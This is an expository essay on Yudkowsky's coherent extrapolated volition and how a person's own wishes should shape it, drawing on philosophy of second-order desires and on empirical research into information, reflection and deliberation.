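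Arbital uses a pizza example to suggest a more modest way to handle the problem. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A sufficiently intelligent helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains this, the helper should fall back on something simpler, such as what the person would pick from all three at once, what they would most enjoy, or letting them choose their own toppings. The helper treats this sensitivity as a warning that the extrapolation has gone too far. This works for pizza because the simpler answers are all acceptable. It would be less reassuring for Fred and Steve, where the simplest answer is to let Fred do what he has decided to do.

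Fred may have his own preferences about how he hears moral arguments. He might want to hear them when he is rested and not when he is angry, and he would probably refuse to listen to one meant to stop him from listening to the rest. These preferences would rule out some of the orders and moods that Marcello worried about because of how Fred wishes to think, a reason that more facts or more time would not have supplied.

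## The view that the person's own wishes should govern the extrapolation

Fred prefers to hear moral arguments when he is rested, which is a wish about himself. Yudkowsky's character clause depends on wishes of this kind, such as a wish to be less angry or more patient. Some philosophers think these wishes should govern the extrapolation. In their view, an improved version of Fred can speak for him only if Fred accepts the improvements, and this applies to knowing more facts as well as to hating less.

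Unlike the knowledge clause, which brings a person's beliefs closer to the facts, the character clause changes a person in the ways they wish to change. Two people who know the same facts and reason equally well may wish to change differently, one becoming gentler and the other tougher, without either having made a mistake that a third person could point out.

Yudkowsky considers a shortcut in which a programmer extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. He asks how the programmer decided that compassion was better. The programmer must have used a human ability to judge emotions, which everyone else has too. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI extrapolate that ability than start from one person's list of good feelings.

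### Wanting not to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such wishes in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to have or do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to crave cigarettes. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move him to act. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. An unwilling addict has the craving and wants not to act on it. Frankfurt called someone a "wanton" if he has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. The character clause could have no effect for such a person.

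Yudkowsky tells two stories about Fred and Steve. In the simpler one, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that killing Steve for Fred would not be helping Fred, and that he would refuse to do it anyway. Fred has already decided against his desire, so a helper can respect that decision. In the longer story, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and the AI needs much more evidence before it can conclude that Fred's volition goes against his decision.

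Fred's plan is motivated by hatred, which conflicts with his belief that hatred never justifies killing. He could resolve this conflict either by giving up the plan or by deciding that hatred is sometimes a good enough reason. The AI therefore also relies on his hope of becoming someone who hates nobody, a forecast that this hope will last, and a run of its model in which Fred has less hatred.

Fred's hope matters because it explains why the AI reduces his hatred and not his scruples. A Fred with fewer scruples would also be consistent, but he would kill Steve without qualms. The forecast matters because the hope might have been a passing mood. The AI also has to model Fred with less hatred, because a calmer Fred might still have thought Steve was dangerous.

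Yudkowsky doesn't explain why he rates this volition as medium-distance, but his definitions suggest a reason. If someone told Fred that he hated Steve, Fred wouldn't readily agree. He would probably repeat that Steve hurts people, because that answer already satisfies him. Changing his mind might take years of argument and growth. But the volition isn't long-distance either, because Fred already understands hatred, murder and regret.

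It is less clear why the second-order wish should win. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority by being about another desire. The same objection applies to Beaulieu's suggestion that a person's ideals are among his motives. If Fred's hope and his hatred are both motives, someone could make him consistent by removing the hope. Frankfurt later answered that a desire's authority depends on whether the person stands behind it wholeheartedly, with no conflict left that he wants to settle. That describes the later Fred fairly well, but the present Fred is hardly wholehearted about giving up hatred, since he is planning a murder.

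People's wishes about themselves can also be worse than the desires they want to lose. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because Jim is his friend, but believes he is doing wrong and that a better boy would turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this case in 1974 to argue that a person's sympathies may be a better guide than his principles. If Huck wished he were strong enough to do what he thinks is his duty, an AI that simply granted the wish would send Jim back to slavery.

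Yudkowsky has a possible answer to this. He says we may want things we would not want to want "if we knew more, thought faster". On this reading, Huck's second-order wish counts only in the form it would take after he had learned more and thought longer. If he understood what slavery was, he might no longer wish to be good at enforcing it. This probably gives the right result for Huck, but it means a person's wishes about himself can't govern the whole extrapolation, because the AI has to apply the knowledge and reasoning clauses before it can determine which of those wishes to follow.

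### Growing wiser without knowing what wisdom is

Yudkowsky discusses the order of these steps in reply to a reader, Samantha Atkins, who suggested that the best vision of the future might belong to a few rare people, and that most others might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answers that he is trying to specify what people would want when they were "wise enough". The AI can find out what "wiser" means only from people's own judgements about wisdom, and it can't take those judgements from people who are already wiser.

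The AI would need to know what wisdom is before it could model a wiser Fred and ask him to define it. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an invented word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." He avoids this circularity by starting with the two clauses that don't mention wisdom. The AI first works out how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. It then models a Fred who is wise by that definition and works out how that Fred would define wisdom.

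Suppose Fred now thinks that a wise person never loses his temper. With more facts and more time, he concludes that a wise person also admits mistakes. The AI models a Fred who does both, and this Fred adds that a wise person seeks out people who disagree with him. The AI then models that Fred. Each round takes the model further from the actual Fred, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep track of the distance. If the definition eventually stops changing, the AI has reached what he calls a steady state. He compares the process to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self, rather than having one's volition reach down and lift one to the top.

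A steady state may be a bad place to stop. Fred's neighbour Gil may think that wisdom means never questioning the village elder. If he became wiser by that definition, he would give the same definition with more conviction, so the process would settle after one round. The definitions might also cycle, if a calm Fred decided that wisdom required passion and a passionate Fred decided that it required calm. The AI would then have to stop after an arbitrary number of rounds.

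Gil is most likely to escape at the beginning, when he learns more facts and thinks for longer before anyone asks him about wisdom, so the knowledge clause strongly influences everything that follows. In his reply, Yudkowsky puts it first in the calculation, together with the reasoning clause. But that doesn't show that the AI may add facts against a person's wishes, and some people would rather not know certain things.

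### A believer who doesn't want to know

Tomas, a hypothetical monk, has belonged to a religious order for twenty years. He wants to stay faithful and would like his faith to be stronger. Learning certain facts about the history of his scripture would end his belief, and he would then no longer wish to be faithful. The AI has to work out whether Tomas would want help staying in the order or leaving it. The same problem arises for an atheist whom some piece of evidence would convert.

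If the AI applies the knowledge clause first, the Tomas in its model learns the facts and stops believing. When it then considers what kind of person he wishes to be, he no longer wishes to be a faithful monk. He wants to be honest about what he has found and to leave.

If the AI applies the character clause first, it starts from Tomas's current wish and models him with the stronger faith he hopes for. This Tomas then learns the same facts, regards them as a trial, gets through it and wants to stay.

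Both versions of Tomas end up with the same information, and each is content with his own choice and sorry for the other, so the AI can't decide between them by checking which one approves of the result. They disagree about whether the facts about the scripture are a reason to stop believing, and the order of the two steps determined which answer each version reached.

The present Tomas might also ask the AI to leave the facts out altogether. The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" in Yudkowsky's formula seems to help him. Yudkowsky explains that a person's volition should take into account only those desires and aspects of personality that the person would want it to. He places this question early in the order of evaluation, so the AI would determine whether Fred wants a certain desire included before it determined what kind of AI Fred's extrapolated volition would want.

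Yudkowsky applies this filter to desires and traits, and doesn't mention facts. But Tomas could achieve much the same effect as excluding facts by excluding his curiosity and his tendency to doubt. He might then still believe even if the model contained every fact about the scripture. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether the present Tomas or the informed one operates the filter. This matters because the present Tomas can use it to protect his faith, while the informed Tomas has already lost that faith and has no reason to exclude his doubts.

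Elsewhere Yudkowsky says he would not object to an AI that tried a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent wishes for humanity, and gave up if the second failed too. He doesn't say what the two orders would be. This rule doesn't settle Tomas's case, because it applies only when an order gives no clear answer, and each order gives a clear answer about him.

It is more useful to find out what Tomas's wish depends on. Perhaps he wants to be faithful to God because he thinks God is there, and would be appalled to spend his life praying to nobody. Then his wish is like Fred's request for box A. Losing it when he learns the truth is a correction by his own standards, and the AI should apply the knowledge clause first. But he might want to keep his vows even if his beliefs were false, because he made a promise or loves the life. Then the facts give him no reason to abandon the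 wish, and if learning them destroyed it anyway, the effect would be more like that of the film that frightened a patient out of a useful operation.

The AI could find out which kind of believer Tomas is by asking its model of the present Tomas a general question: if some facts would end your faith, would you want others to take them into account when they make decisions for you? He can answer this without hearing anything about the scripture. But he may have no settled view, or his answer may depend on whether the question is described as one about honesty or about loyalty. Yudkowsky would count this as muddle, and an AI that followed his advice would be wary of acting on either answer.

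There is a case for letting Tomas bind his later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, who plans to give the peasants the great estates he will one day inherit. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to, and tells her to regard a man without his ideals as someone else. If he does change his mind, refusing him will be painful for her because he will be a real man whom she loves, asking for his property. The Tomas who lost his faith exists only in the AI's model, so it seems easier to say that the present Tomas should have his way.

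On the other hand, refusing to learn a fact is different from forbidding anyone to use it. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the test that would tell them whether they will develop it, but one of them might still be glad if a friend who secretly knew the result steered him away from a bad thirty-year investment. An AI could treat Tomas similarly, since it doesn't have to tell him anything. Yudkowsky suspects that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning. But Tomas would then see the AI stop supporting his order without learning why, and would have no chance to correct it if it had misunderstood him.

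Yudkowsky allows people to reject the entire procedure. If humanity turned out not to want a machine without an immortal soul predicting its choices, he expects the attempt to fail early and harmlessly. However, the AI would discover this refusal by successfully extrapolating people, so the refusal could come too late for someone who objected to being extrapolated in the first place.

### Whose acceptance counts

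Rosati doubted that an empathetic advisor would have any standing with a person who lacked empathy, and her own proposal gives the present person a say from the start. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains it as a version of internalism, the view that something can be good for a person only if it has some connection with what that person could care about. Rosati requires two such connections. For leaving the order to be best for Tomas, he must first be someone who would want this for his actual self when judging under ideal conditions, such as having full information and making no errors of reasoning. Second, the actual Tomas must care what he would want under those conditions, and he must care in an ordinary state of mind, when he isn't drunk, delusional, severely depressed or overcome by emotion.

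Tomas only needs to regard his ideal self as worth listening to; he doesn't need to know what that self would say. If he respects only the advice he would give himself after long prayer, then even a fully informed version of himself who tells him to leave fails this requirement.

Hawkins doubts that any set of conditions can meet both requirements for everyone. People disagree about which conditions make a judgement trustworthy. Some people, even when sober, give authority to judgements that are poorly informed or irrational, and are hard to talk out of it. Even if some set of conditions reliably revealed each person's good, some people wouldn't care what they would want under those conditions.

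One of her examples is Maud, an ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, Maud would do best to change her religious outlook, but a full description of the pleasant life she could have would not attract her at all. Another is Martha, an artist with recurring depression. A drug would end the depression and allow her to have relationships she can't have now, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her much less creative. Even if life with the drug would be the best one open to her, she might understand all this and still not want to become that person.

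Hawkins concludes that what would be good for people in the future need not move them now. She requires a connection with the person's responses only for goods the person already has. For example, writing can't be good in itself for Samia, a journalist who gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it and sees no value in it. Likewise, a pleasant life would be good for Maud only if she responded to it once she had it.

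This is a reasonable position about what is good for someone, but it would be a dangerous rule for an AI. Almost anyone would respond well to a new life if the AI had altered them enough first. A doctor may be right that Martha would be better off with the drug, but it would still be wrong to give it to her without her consent. So even if Hawkins has shown that Rosati's second requirement is wrong as a condition on a person's good, something like it may be right as a condition for acting on that person's behalf.

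If people trust different conditions, one could let each person choose. The informed versions of Anna, who was wondering whether to have a child, disagreed with one another. They could vote, but someone would have to set the rules and decide which versions took part. Alternatively, the actual Anna could hear them all and appoint one, as people appoint a trustee. She is the only one of them who exists, and she will have to live with the choice. It may seem odd to let her decide when her ignorance about parenthood was the reason for consulting advisors, but hearing their reasons would leave her better informed without turning her into one of them.

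Some philosophers conclude, more radically, that Anna can't simply discover who she would ideally be and must at some point decide. They point out that only a few things could determine the correct way to improve her, and they argue that none of them does. The world contains no fact about how forgiving she should be. Her present wishes may conflict, and if they settled the question, she could never be mistaken about how to improve herself. The wishes of an improved Anna depend on how someone improved her, so appealing to them assumes the answer. On this view, Anna may reject an ideal version of herself even if every method of extrapolation leads to it.

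Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says that some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions people haven't yet made, and that the AI should leave those options open. But he means choices that nobody can predict. If Anna's decision gives an ideal its authority over her, even a correct prediction of that decision isn't enough, just as predicting whom a friend will marry doesn't make the friend married.

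### Wishes that stand in the way of their own correction

The main danger of letting people's present wishes govern is that the people who are most mistaken may also be the least willing to correct their mistakes. Maud wants to remain an ascetic, and Gil wants to remain obedient. Yudkowsky raises the problem on a larger scale when he considers whether someone should inspect the results of an extrapolation before the AI acts on them. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800. Some would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery in every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and expects that something about a much better future would horrify people today too.

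The best reply is to separate how people wish to be from what they think being that way involves. An abolitionist of 1800 might have wished to be just while believing that a just person could oppose interracial marriage. He would have been mistaken about what his own wish required. If the AI follows his wish to be just, and uses knowledge and argument to work out what justice requires, the extrapolation can move well beyond the opinions of 1800 without imposing anyone else's ideals on him. Yudkowsky similarly writes that he may have some good in him that he hasn't noticed but "would acknowledge if shown".

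This reply also explains why defenders of a person's own wishes can't simply set those wishes aside when the results look bad. Anyone who overrules the abolitionist must rely on someone else's wish or ideal, so the choice is between starting from his wishes and starting from another person's.

But the abolitionist had specific wishes as well as general ones. He may have wanted both to be just and to be a man who would never accept his daughter's marriage to a black man. The AI has to put the first wish above the second, and he might not have agreed that it mattered more. If the AI always prefers the most general wish, it can justify nearly anything, because nearly everyone wishes to be good in some sense. The reply is most convincing when the person would accept each step as a better understanding of what he wanted. It doesn't help with Maud unless she has some wish, perhaps to serve God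 well, that could lead her to reconsider whether God objects to pleasure.

Some people have no wishes that could guide their improvement. Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult, though its parents want this for it. An AI that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might produce an extremely capable infant, and he regards this as following a philosophy to a disastrous result. He would have humanity as a whole decide such cases, and suggests that people might require every child to grow up before choosing what to become next. If he is right, other people's wishes have to guide the extrapolation at least at the start of life.

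He also considers the possibility that few adults really wish to be better people. He thinks this is unlikely, since the aspiration seems to exist in every culture, but he calls his impression "worthless reasoning" and admits he could be wrong. If he is, the character clause would leave most people much as they are, and any improvement would have to come from the other clauses.

### Growing up in company

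The growing-up clause brings in the influence of other people. Some of it comes through facts and arguments, which the knowledge and reasoning clauses already cover. But people also change through affection, trust, shame, imitation and the roles they take on. A man may become patient because he has a slow apprentice, or honest because he married someone who can't stand lies. Studying alone would not have the same effect, even with every book available.

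For this reason the clause changes beliefs, reasoning and ends together. Suppose Fred spends a year repairing boats with Steve's brother. He learns why Steve behaves so badly, which changes his beliefs. He picks up the brother's habit of hearing both sides before judging anyone, which changes his reasoning. He also grows fond of the family, so Steve's death now matters to him in a way it didn't before. Fred believed what the brother said about Steve because he liked the brother, and he liked him partly because he was fair. If Fred no longer wants to kill Steve at the end of the year, it would be hopeless to try to work out how much of that came from his new beliefs, his new reasoning or his new ends.

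Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably too complicated to predict in detail, but says the same of individual volition. He wants the AI to predict what it can and count the rest as spread. He also hopes that people's wishes will fit together better as they grow kinder. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, add up. If growing up together tends to make people more like Gandhi and King, it should also make humanity's wishes more coherent.

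However, the AI would not include every social influence. Yudkowsky says that such forces are taken into account "if we want them to be", so people's wishes also govern the growing-up clause. Most people would exclude propaganda, bullying and advertisements that exploit their weaknesses. But Tomas's order might want to exclude everyone outside it, and the leaders of abusive sects isolate their followers to keep out outside influence. The people a group most wants to exclude may be the ones who could have persuaded it to let them in. So, as with the believer, it matters whether people choose their influences before or after those influences have had a chance to affect them.

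A simple model shows how much the choice of influences can matter. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly revise their opinions by averaging them with other people's. Suppose Lena thinks that people should give none of their income to strangers, and Omar thinks they should give 10 per cent. In each round, Lena gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Omar's 0.1, while Omar weights the two equally. After one round Lena's figure is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 per cent, and Omar's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 per cent. After two rounds they are at 1.4 and 3 per cent, and they eventually agree on about 1.7 per cent. If Omar instead gave his own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Lena weighted the two equally, they would agree on about 8.3 per cent.

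They reach complete agreement in both cases, and no fact or argument about giving plays any part in it. The figure they agree on depends on their starting points and on how much each listens to the other. In 2002, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a version of the model in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. If Lena and Omar each ignored anyone who differed from them by more than 5 points, they would stay at 0 and 10 forever and never agree. People in real conversations also give each other reasons, but the model shows that agreement among people who have grown up together is not in itself a sign that they have found what they all wanted.

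Another, more general reason to doubt that growing up together would make everyone agree is that a custom can last simply because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. People learn much of what counts as proper behaviour from those around them, who approve when they conform and object when they don't. One village may leave a farm to the eldest child and another divide it equally, and each arrangement may work well as long as people can rely on it. The two villages could know the same facts, reason equally well and treat one another kindly for centuries without agreeing about inheritance.

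Under Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where wishes cohere, the AI could leave each village to its own customs. This works well for inheritance as long as nobody feels wronged, but less well if one village believes the other is treating its daughters cruelly, because leaving the custom alone then goes against what the first village wants.

The word "together" in the clause raises a similar problem, since people may disagree about whom they want to grow up with. Tomas may want to spend the next fifty years developing only with his order. Another person may want to grow up with the whole of humanity, including Tomas, and the AI can't extrapolate both of them as they wish.

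## Experiments that vary information, reasoning and discussion separately

Researchers have tested weak forms of the knowledge, reasoning and growing-up clauses of Yudkowsky's formula by telling people facts, making them wait before answering or putting them in a room to talk. They have barely tested the character clause. Most of this work is in political science, where researchers have long asked what voters would want if they were better informed.

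### Estimating what informed voters would want

The cheapest method uses a survey in which some people already know more than others. Researchers use the answers of the well-informed to estimate what the rest would want if they knew as much, without having to inform anyone.

The political scientist Larry Bartels did this in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He tested two reassuring ideas. The first is that people who know little about politics can use shortcuts, such as party labels, to vote as they would if fully informed. The second is that any remaining errors cancel out across millions of voters. He used surveys of the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, in which interviewers rated how much each respondent seemed to know about politics.

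Bartels allowed characteristics such as age, income, religion and occupation to affect the votes of well-informed and badly informed people differently. In a made-up example, 70 per cent of the least informed shopkeepers of a certain age and region vote for the incumbent, but only 50 per cent of the best informed do. A shopkeeper a quarter of the way up the information scale then has a 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 per cent chance of voting for the incumbent. Bartels would estimate his fully informed vote by moving him to the top of the scale and keeping his other characteristics the same, which gives 50 per cent. His lack of information therefore raises the incumbent's chance of getting his vote by 15 percentage points. Bartels's actual equations work in the same way, but are a little more complicated because they have to keep every probability between 0 and 100 per cent.

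Bartels found that voters' actual probabilities of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points on average from his estimates of what they would be if the voters were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly, that individual voters' choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

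In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied a similar method to more than forty policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, measuring knowledge mainly with political quiz questions. He concluded that polls often misrepresent what a better-informed public would want, partly because most people know little about politics and partly because some social groups know much less than others. If rich people know which policies would benefit them and poor people don't, a poll will reflect the interests of the rich more accurately. Althaus made no prediction about what informed people ought to prefer, and counted any reliable difference as an effect of information. This makes it hard to accuse him of rigging the answer, but it also means that his results don't show that information caused the differences.

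Informed people differ from uninformed people in many other ways. They tend to be more interested in politics, remember more of what they read and have friends who talk about the news. Some are probably better at reasoning, and an interviewer may mistake a confident talker for a knowledgeable one. Bartels could adjust for education and income, but the survey had no good measure of how carefully people think or how much they care about others. Moving someone up the information scale may therefore also give him the reasoning and concerns of the people already there. In 2011, Matthew Levendusky compared informed and uninformed people who were more alike and found smaller effects of information.

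Calling someone "fully informed" because an interviewer gave them the top rating on a five-step scale also overstates what they know. They may follow the news closely and still not know a fact that would change their mind about a policy.

### Telling people one fact

Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, addressed the main weakness of these estimates by choosing at random who would receive information. In a national survey, he told some respondents that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid made up only a tiny share of the federal budget, and then asked everyone about spending on prisons and foreign aid. Random assignment meant that those who heard the facts were, on average, no cleverer, kinder or more interested in politics than those who did not.

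Those who heard the facts were less keen to build prisons or cut aid. This is the best evidence in this literature that adding facts is a separate step, because a sentence or two changed what people wanted the government to do, and there was no time for their characters to change. The simplest explanation, as with Fred's boxes, is that people had wanted less crime and a sensible budget all along but had been wrong about the current state of both.

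Gilens also found that scores for general political knowledge did not capture these effects. A person can know who controls the Senate and still believe that crime is rising. Bartels's and Althaus's estimates may therefore miss some of the effect of facts, even though they also count differences that come from interest or intelligence as effects of facts.

Gilens's other main finding was that the new facts most influenced the people who already knew the most about politics. He suggests that general knowledge, and the mental abilities that come with it, help people work a new fact into their judgements. If so, the effect of a fact depends on who is thinking about it, which makes the separate step harder to defend. The same was true of the locked box, where the news about the money was useless to a Fred who couldn't open the lock. However, Gilens did not assign general knowledge at random,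 so the people who responded more may have differed in some other way.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from new beliefs. Someone who hears that crime is falling just before being asked about prisons learns a fact but also has it fresh in mind, so part of the change may be due to salience. Researchers could test this by telling the same fact to people who already knew it. If their answers also changed, the reminder must have caused part of the change.

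Other facts have hardly any effect. In 2019, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported seven survey experiments, run over eleven years, in which they corrected Americans' overestimates of the number of immigrants in the country. The corrections made people's estimates (p in the model) more accurate but did little to change their attitudes to immigration (the choice). Perhaps the number of immigrants had never been the reason for those attitudes, just as Steve's habit of hurting people was not Fred's real reason for wanting him dead. Or perhaps one statistic was too little to shift an attitude held for many reasons. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that correcting a belief that seems relevant can leave a preference largely unchanged.

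### Learning and talking

People who are given facts in a survey don't discuss them. Studies of citizens' panels are closer to Yudkowsky's fuller formula, because panel members learn, think and talk, and researchers can ask which of these changes their minds.

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) analysed a citizens' jury in which a dozen residents of Far North Queensland, Australia, met for four days to consider what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the rainforest. The jurors first heard from witnesses and visited the road, then discussed the options among themselves. The researchers measured the jurors' attitudes before the jury began, after the information phase and at the end.

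The attitudes changed more during the information phase than during discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer therefore think advocates of deliberation pay too much attention to public talk and too little to what they call "deliberation within", the thinking people do on their own when they take in information and imagine other people's points of view.

This result suggests that much of the change attributed to growing up together might happen without much interaction with others. But it doesn't isolate the knowledge clause, because the jurors were learning and thinking at the same time. Discussion also came second, when the jurors had already made many of their changes, and it might have had more effect if it had come first. A jury of a dozen people is too small to give confidence that the pattern would recur on another issue.

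Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, used random assignment to deal with the order. They ran their experiment within a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public studies an issue, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. While an ordinary poll records people's present opinions, a deliberative poll is meant to find "the opinions they would hold if they knew and thought more", which is close to a summary of Yudkowsky's first two clauses.

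The poll took place in March 2002 and covered two issues in the region around New Haven, Connecticut: whether to expand passenger flights at the local airport, and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar and colleagues interviewed 1,032 people by telephone, and 133 of them came for the weekend. Eight small groups, with 64 participants in total, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon. Another eight groups, with 68 participants, discussed them in the reverse order. The participants answered the same questions at the first interview, after the first session and at the end of the weekend.

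The answers from the middle of Saturday are the most useful. By then everyone had received the invitation and the briefing papers and had spent a session deliberating, half about the airport and half about taxes. If deliberating about taxes changes people's minds about taxes, the two groups should differ in their views on taxes. Any change that both groups share must have come from something else, such as the briefing papers, conversations at home or events in the news.

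On taxes, the sessions themselves produced most of the change. They had a smaller effect on views about the airport, although participants became noticeably less keen on expansion between the first interview and the middle of Saturday. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the randomised-trials research network J-PAL, suggests that the effect may have been smaller because the airport was already a prominent issue that people had heard and discussed a good deal about. That is plausible, and other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less familiar issues, but two issues are too few to test it.

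The New Haven and Queensland studies separated information from discussion differently, so the New Haven result for taxes may not really conflict with the Queensland one. Hearing from experts counted as information in Queensland, whereas the formal sessions in New Haven included both questioning experts and small-group discussions. We therefore can't tell from the New Haven experiment whether people changed their minds about taxes because they learned something from an official or because a neighbour made a good point.

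It also doesn't show what kind of change they underwent. Farrar and colleagues mention two possibilities. Participants may draw more accurate connections between policies and the values they already hold, or they may reweight their values, in particular by caring more about the wider public. In the terms used earlier, the first is a change in p or r and the second is a change in u. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with each policy, and either process could produce the same answer. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure people's values, as well as their opinions about flights and taxes, before and after the weekend.

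### Time to think

Experiments on reasoning usually keep the facts of a case fixed and vary how long or how carefully people think about it. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published one that also varied the argument people read. Participants first read a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, which nearly everyone condemns at first. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people's disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children, a danger the siblings had avoided by using contraception. The weak one was that making love increases the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to wait two minutes before giving their judgement, while others answered at once.

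The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but seemingly only when they had two minutes to reflect. This would show that the effects of new content and time to think depend on each other.

However, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two failed replications with Czech students, both much larger than the original experiment and with the analysis registered in advance. In the first, with 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made a detectable difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but equally so with and without the wait. The replicators conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on something about the setting or the participants.

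We can't infer much about reflection in general from either result. People made to wait two minutes may not spend them reflecting, and incest is one of the hardest subjects on which to change anyone's mind. But several other findings about reflection and moral judgement have also been difficult to repeat, including the claim that reflection makes people readier to sacrifice one person to save several. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes newer research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. If that is right, thinking harder does affect moral judgement, but not in the way many psychologists had expected.

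Professional philosophers have spent much longer than a couple of minutes reasoning, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman have tested whether this makes their moral judgments less sensitive to the order in which they consider cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of moral dilemmas to more than 300 philosophers, as well as to other academics and members of the public. In one case from the trolley problem, you can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, and in the other you can save them only by pushing someone into its path. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. Order affected the philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards.

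In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of order on philosophers' judgments. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem, were experts on the issues involved, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

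This is the nearest thing to an experimental test of Marcello's worry that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they meet the arguments. Its support for him is limited because the philosophers volunteered for an online questionnaire, they answered more quickly than philosophers usually do, and an effect on two ratings given minutes apart may not last until the next day. Still, anyone who hopes that enough reasoning will make order irrelevant has to explain why years of training did so little to reduce the effect.

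### Did people come closer together?

Yudkowsky expected that knowing more and thinking better would reduce disagreement. Researchers have checked for this less often than for changes of mind, and when they have, they have mostly found that people change their views without agreeing much more.

*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, defines "full-consideration" attitudes as those people would have with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. Deliberation should bring people nearer to these attitudes, but critics worry that social pressure will push them elsewhere, for example by making everyone in a group think alike. The paper examines 21 deliberative polls, covering about 2,600 combinations of a small group and an issue, and finds that the spread of opinion within groups shrank only slightly. This is reassuring about social pressure, but less encouraging for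 anyone who expected a weekend of facts and argument to produce agreement. Full-consideration attitudes might themselves be quite diverse, however.

Deliberation may help people agree on what they disagree about. Farrar and colleagues measured this with a property called single-peakedness. Suppose people rank three options for the airport: end passenger flights, maintain them or expand them. If everyone places these on a scale from less to more, nobody will rank "maintain" last. The rankings are then single-peaked, and majority votes between pairs of options can't produce a cycle in which every option loses to another.

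Real groups are almost never perfectly single-peaked, so the researchers calculate S = m/n, where n is the number of people and m is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings fit a single line. Suppose 100 people rank the options, and 20 put "maintain" last, 30 put "expand" last and 50 put "end" last. The line that fits the most people has "maintain" in the middle. It fits 80 of them, so S is 0.8. If only 10 people put "maintain" last after a weekend of discussion, S rises to 0.9, even if half the group still wants more flights and the other half wants none.

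In earlier deliberative polls, S generally rose, and the participants who finished with the most knowledge accounted for most of the rise. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people may work out a natural order for themselves, develop one together, or just pick up the order that politicians conventionally use. Only working out an order for oneself looks much like better reasoning.

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer proposes another way to judge a group's reasoning without requiring its members to agree. It compares how far each pair of people agree about the relevant considerations with how far they agree about what to do. Two people should favour similar policies if they see the issue in the same way, but may reasonably differ if they don't. The approach rests on the idea that people reason badly alone but fairly well in groups. If so, this is another reason to doubt that the reasoning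 clause and the growing-up clause can be separated, because being in a group would be one of the main things that makes people think better.

Experiments in which people simply read information also tend to leave their disagreements in place. Alexander Coppock brought many of them together in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) and concluded that the same information usually moves people on opposite sides slightly in the same direction, by about the same amount. If support for a policy is 30 per cent in one party and 70 per cent in the other, and a new fact raises it by 5 points in both, support is now 35 and 75 per cent and the gap is still 40 points.

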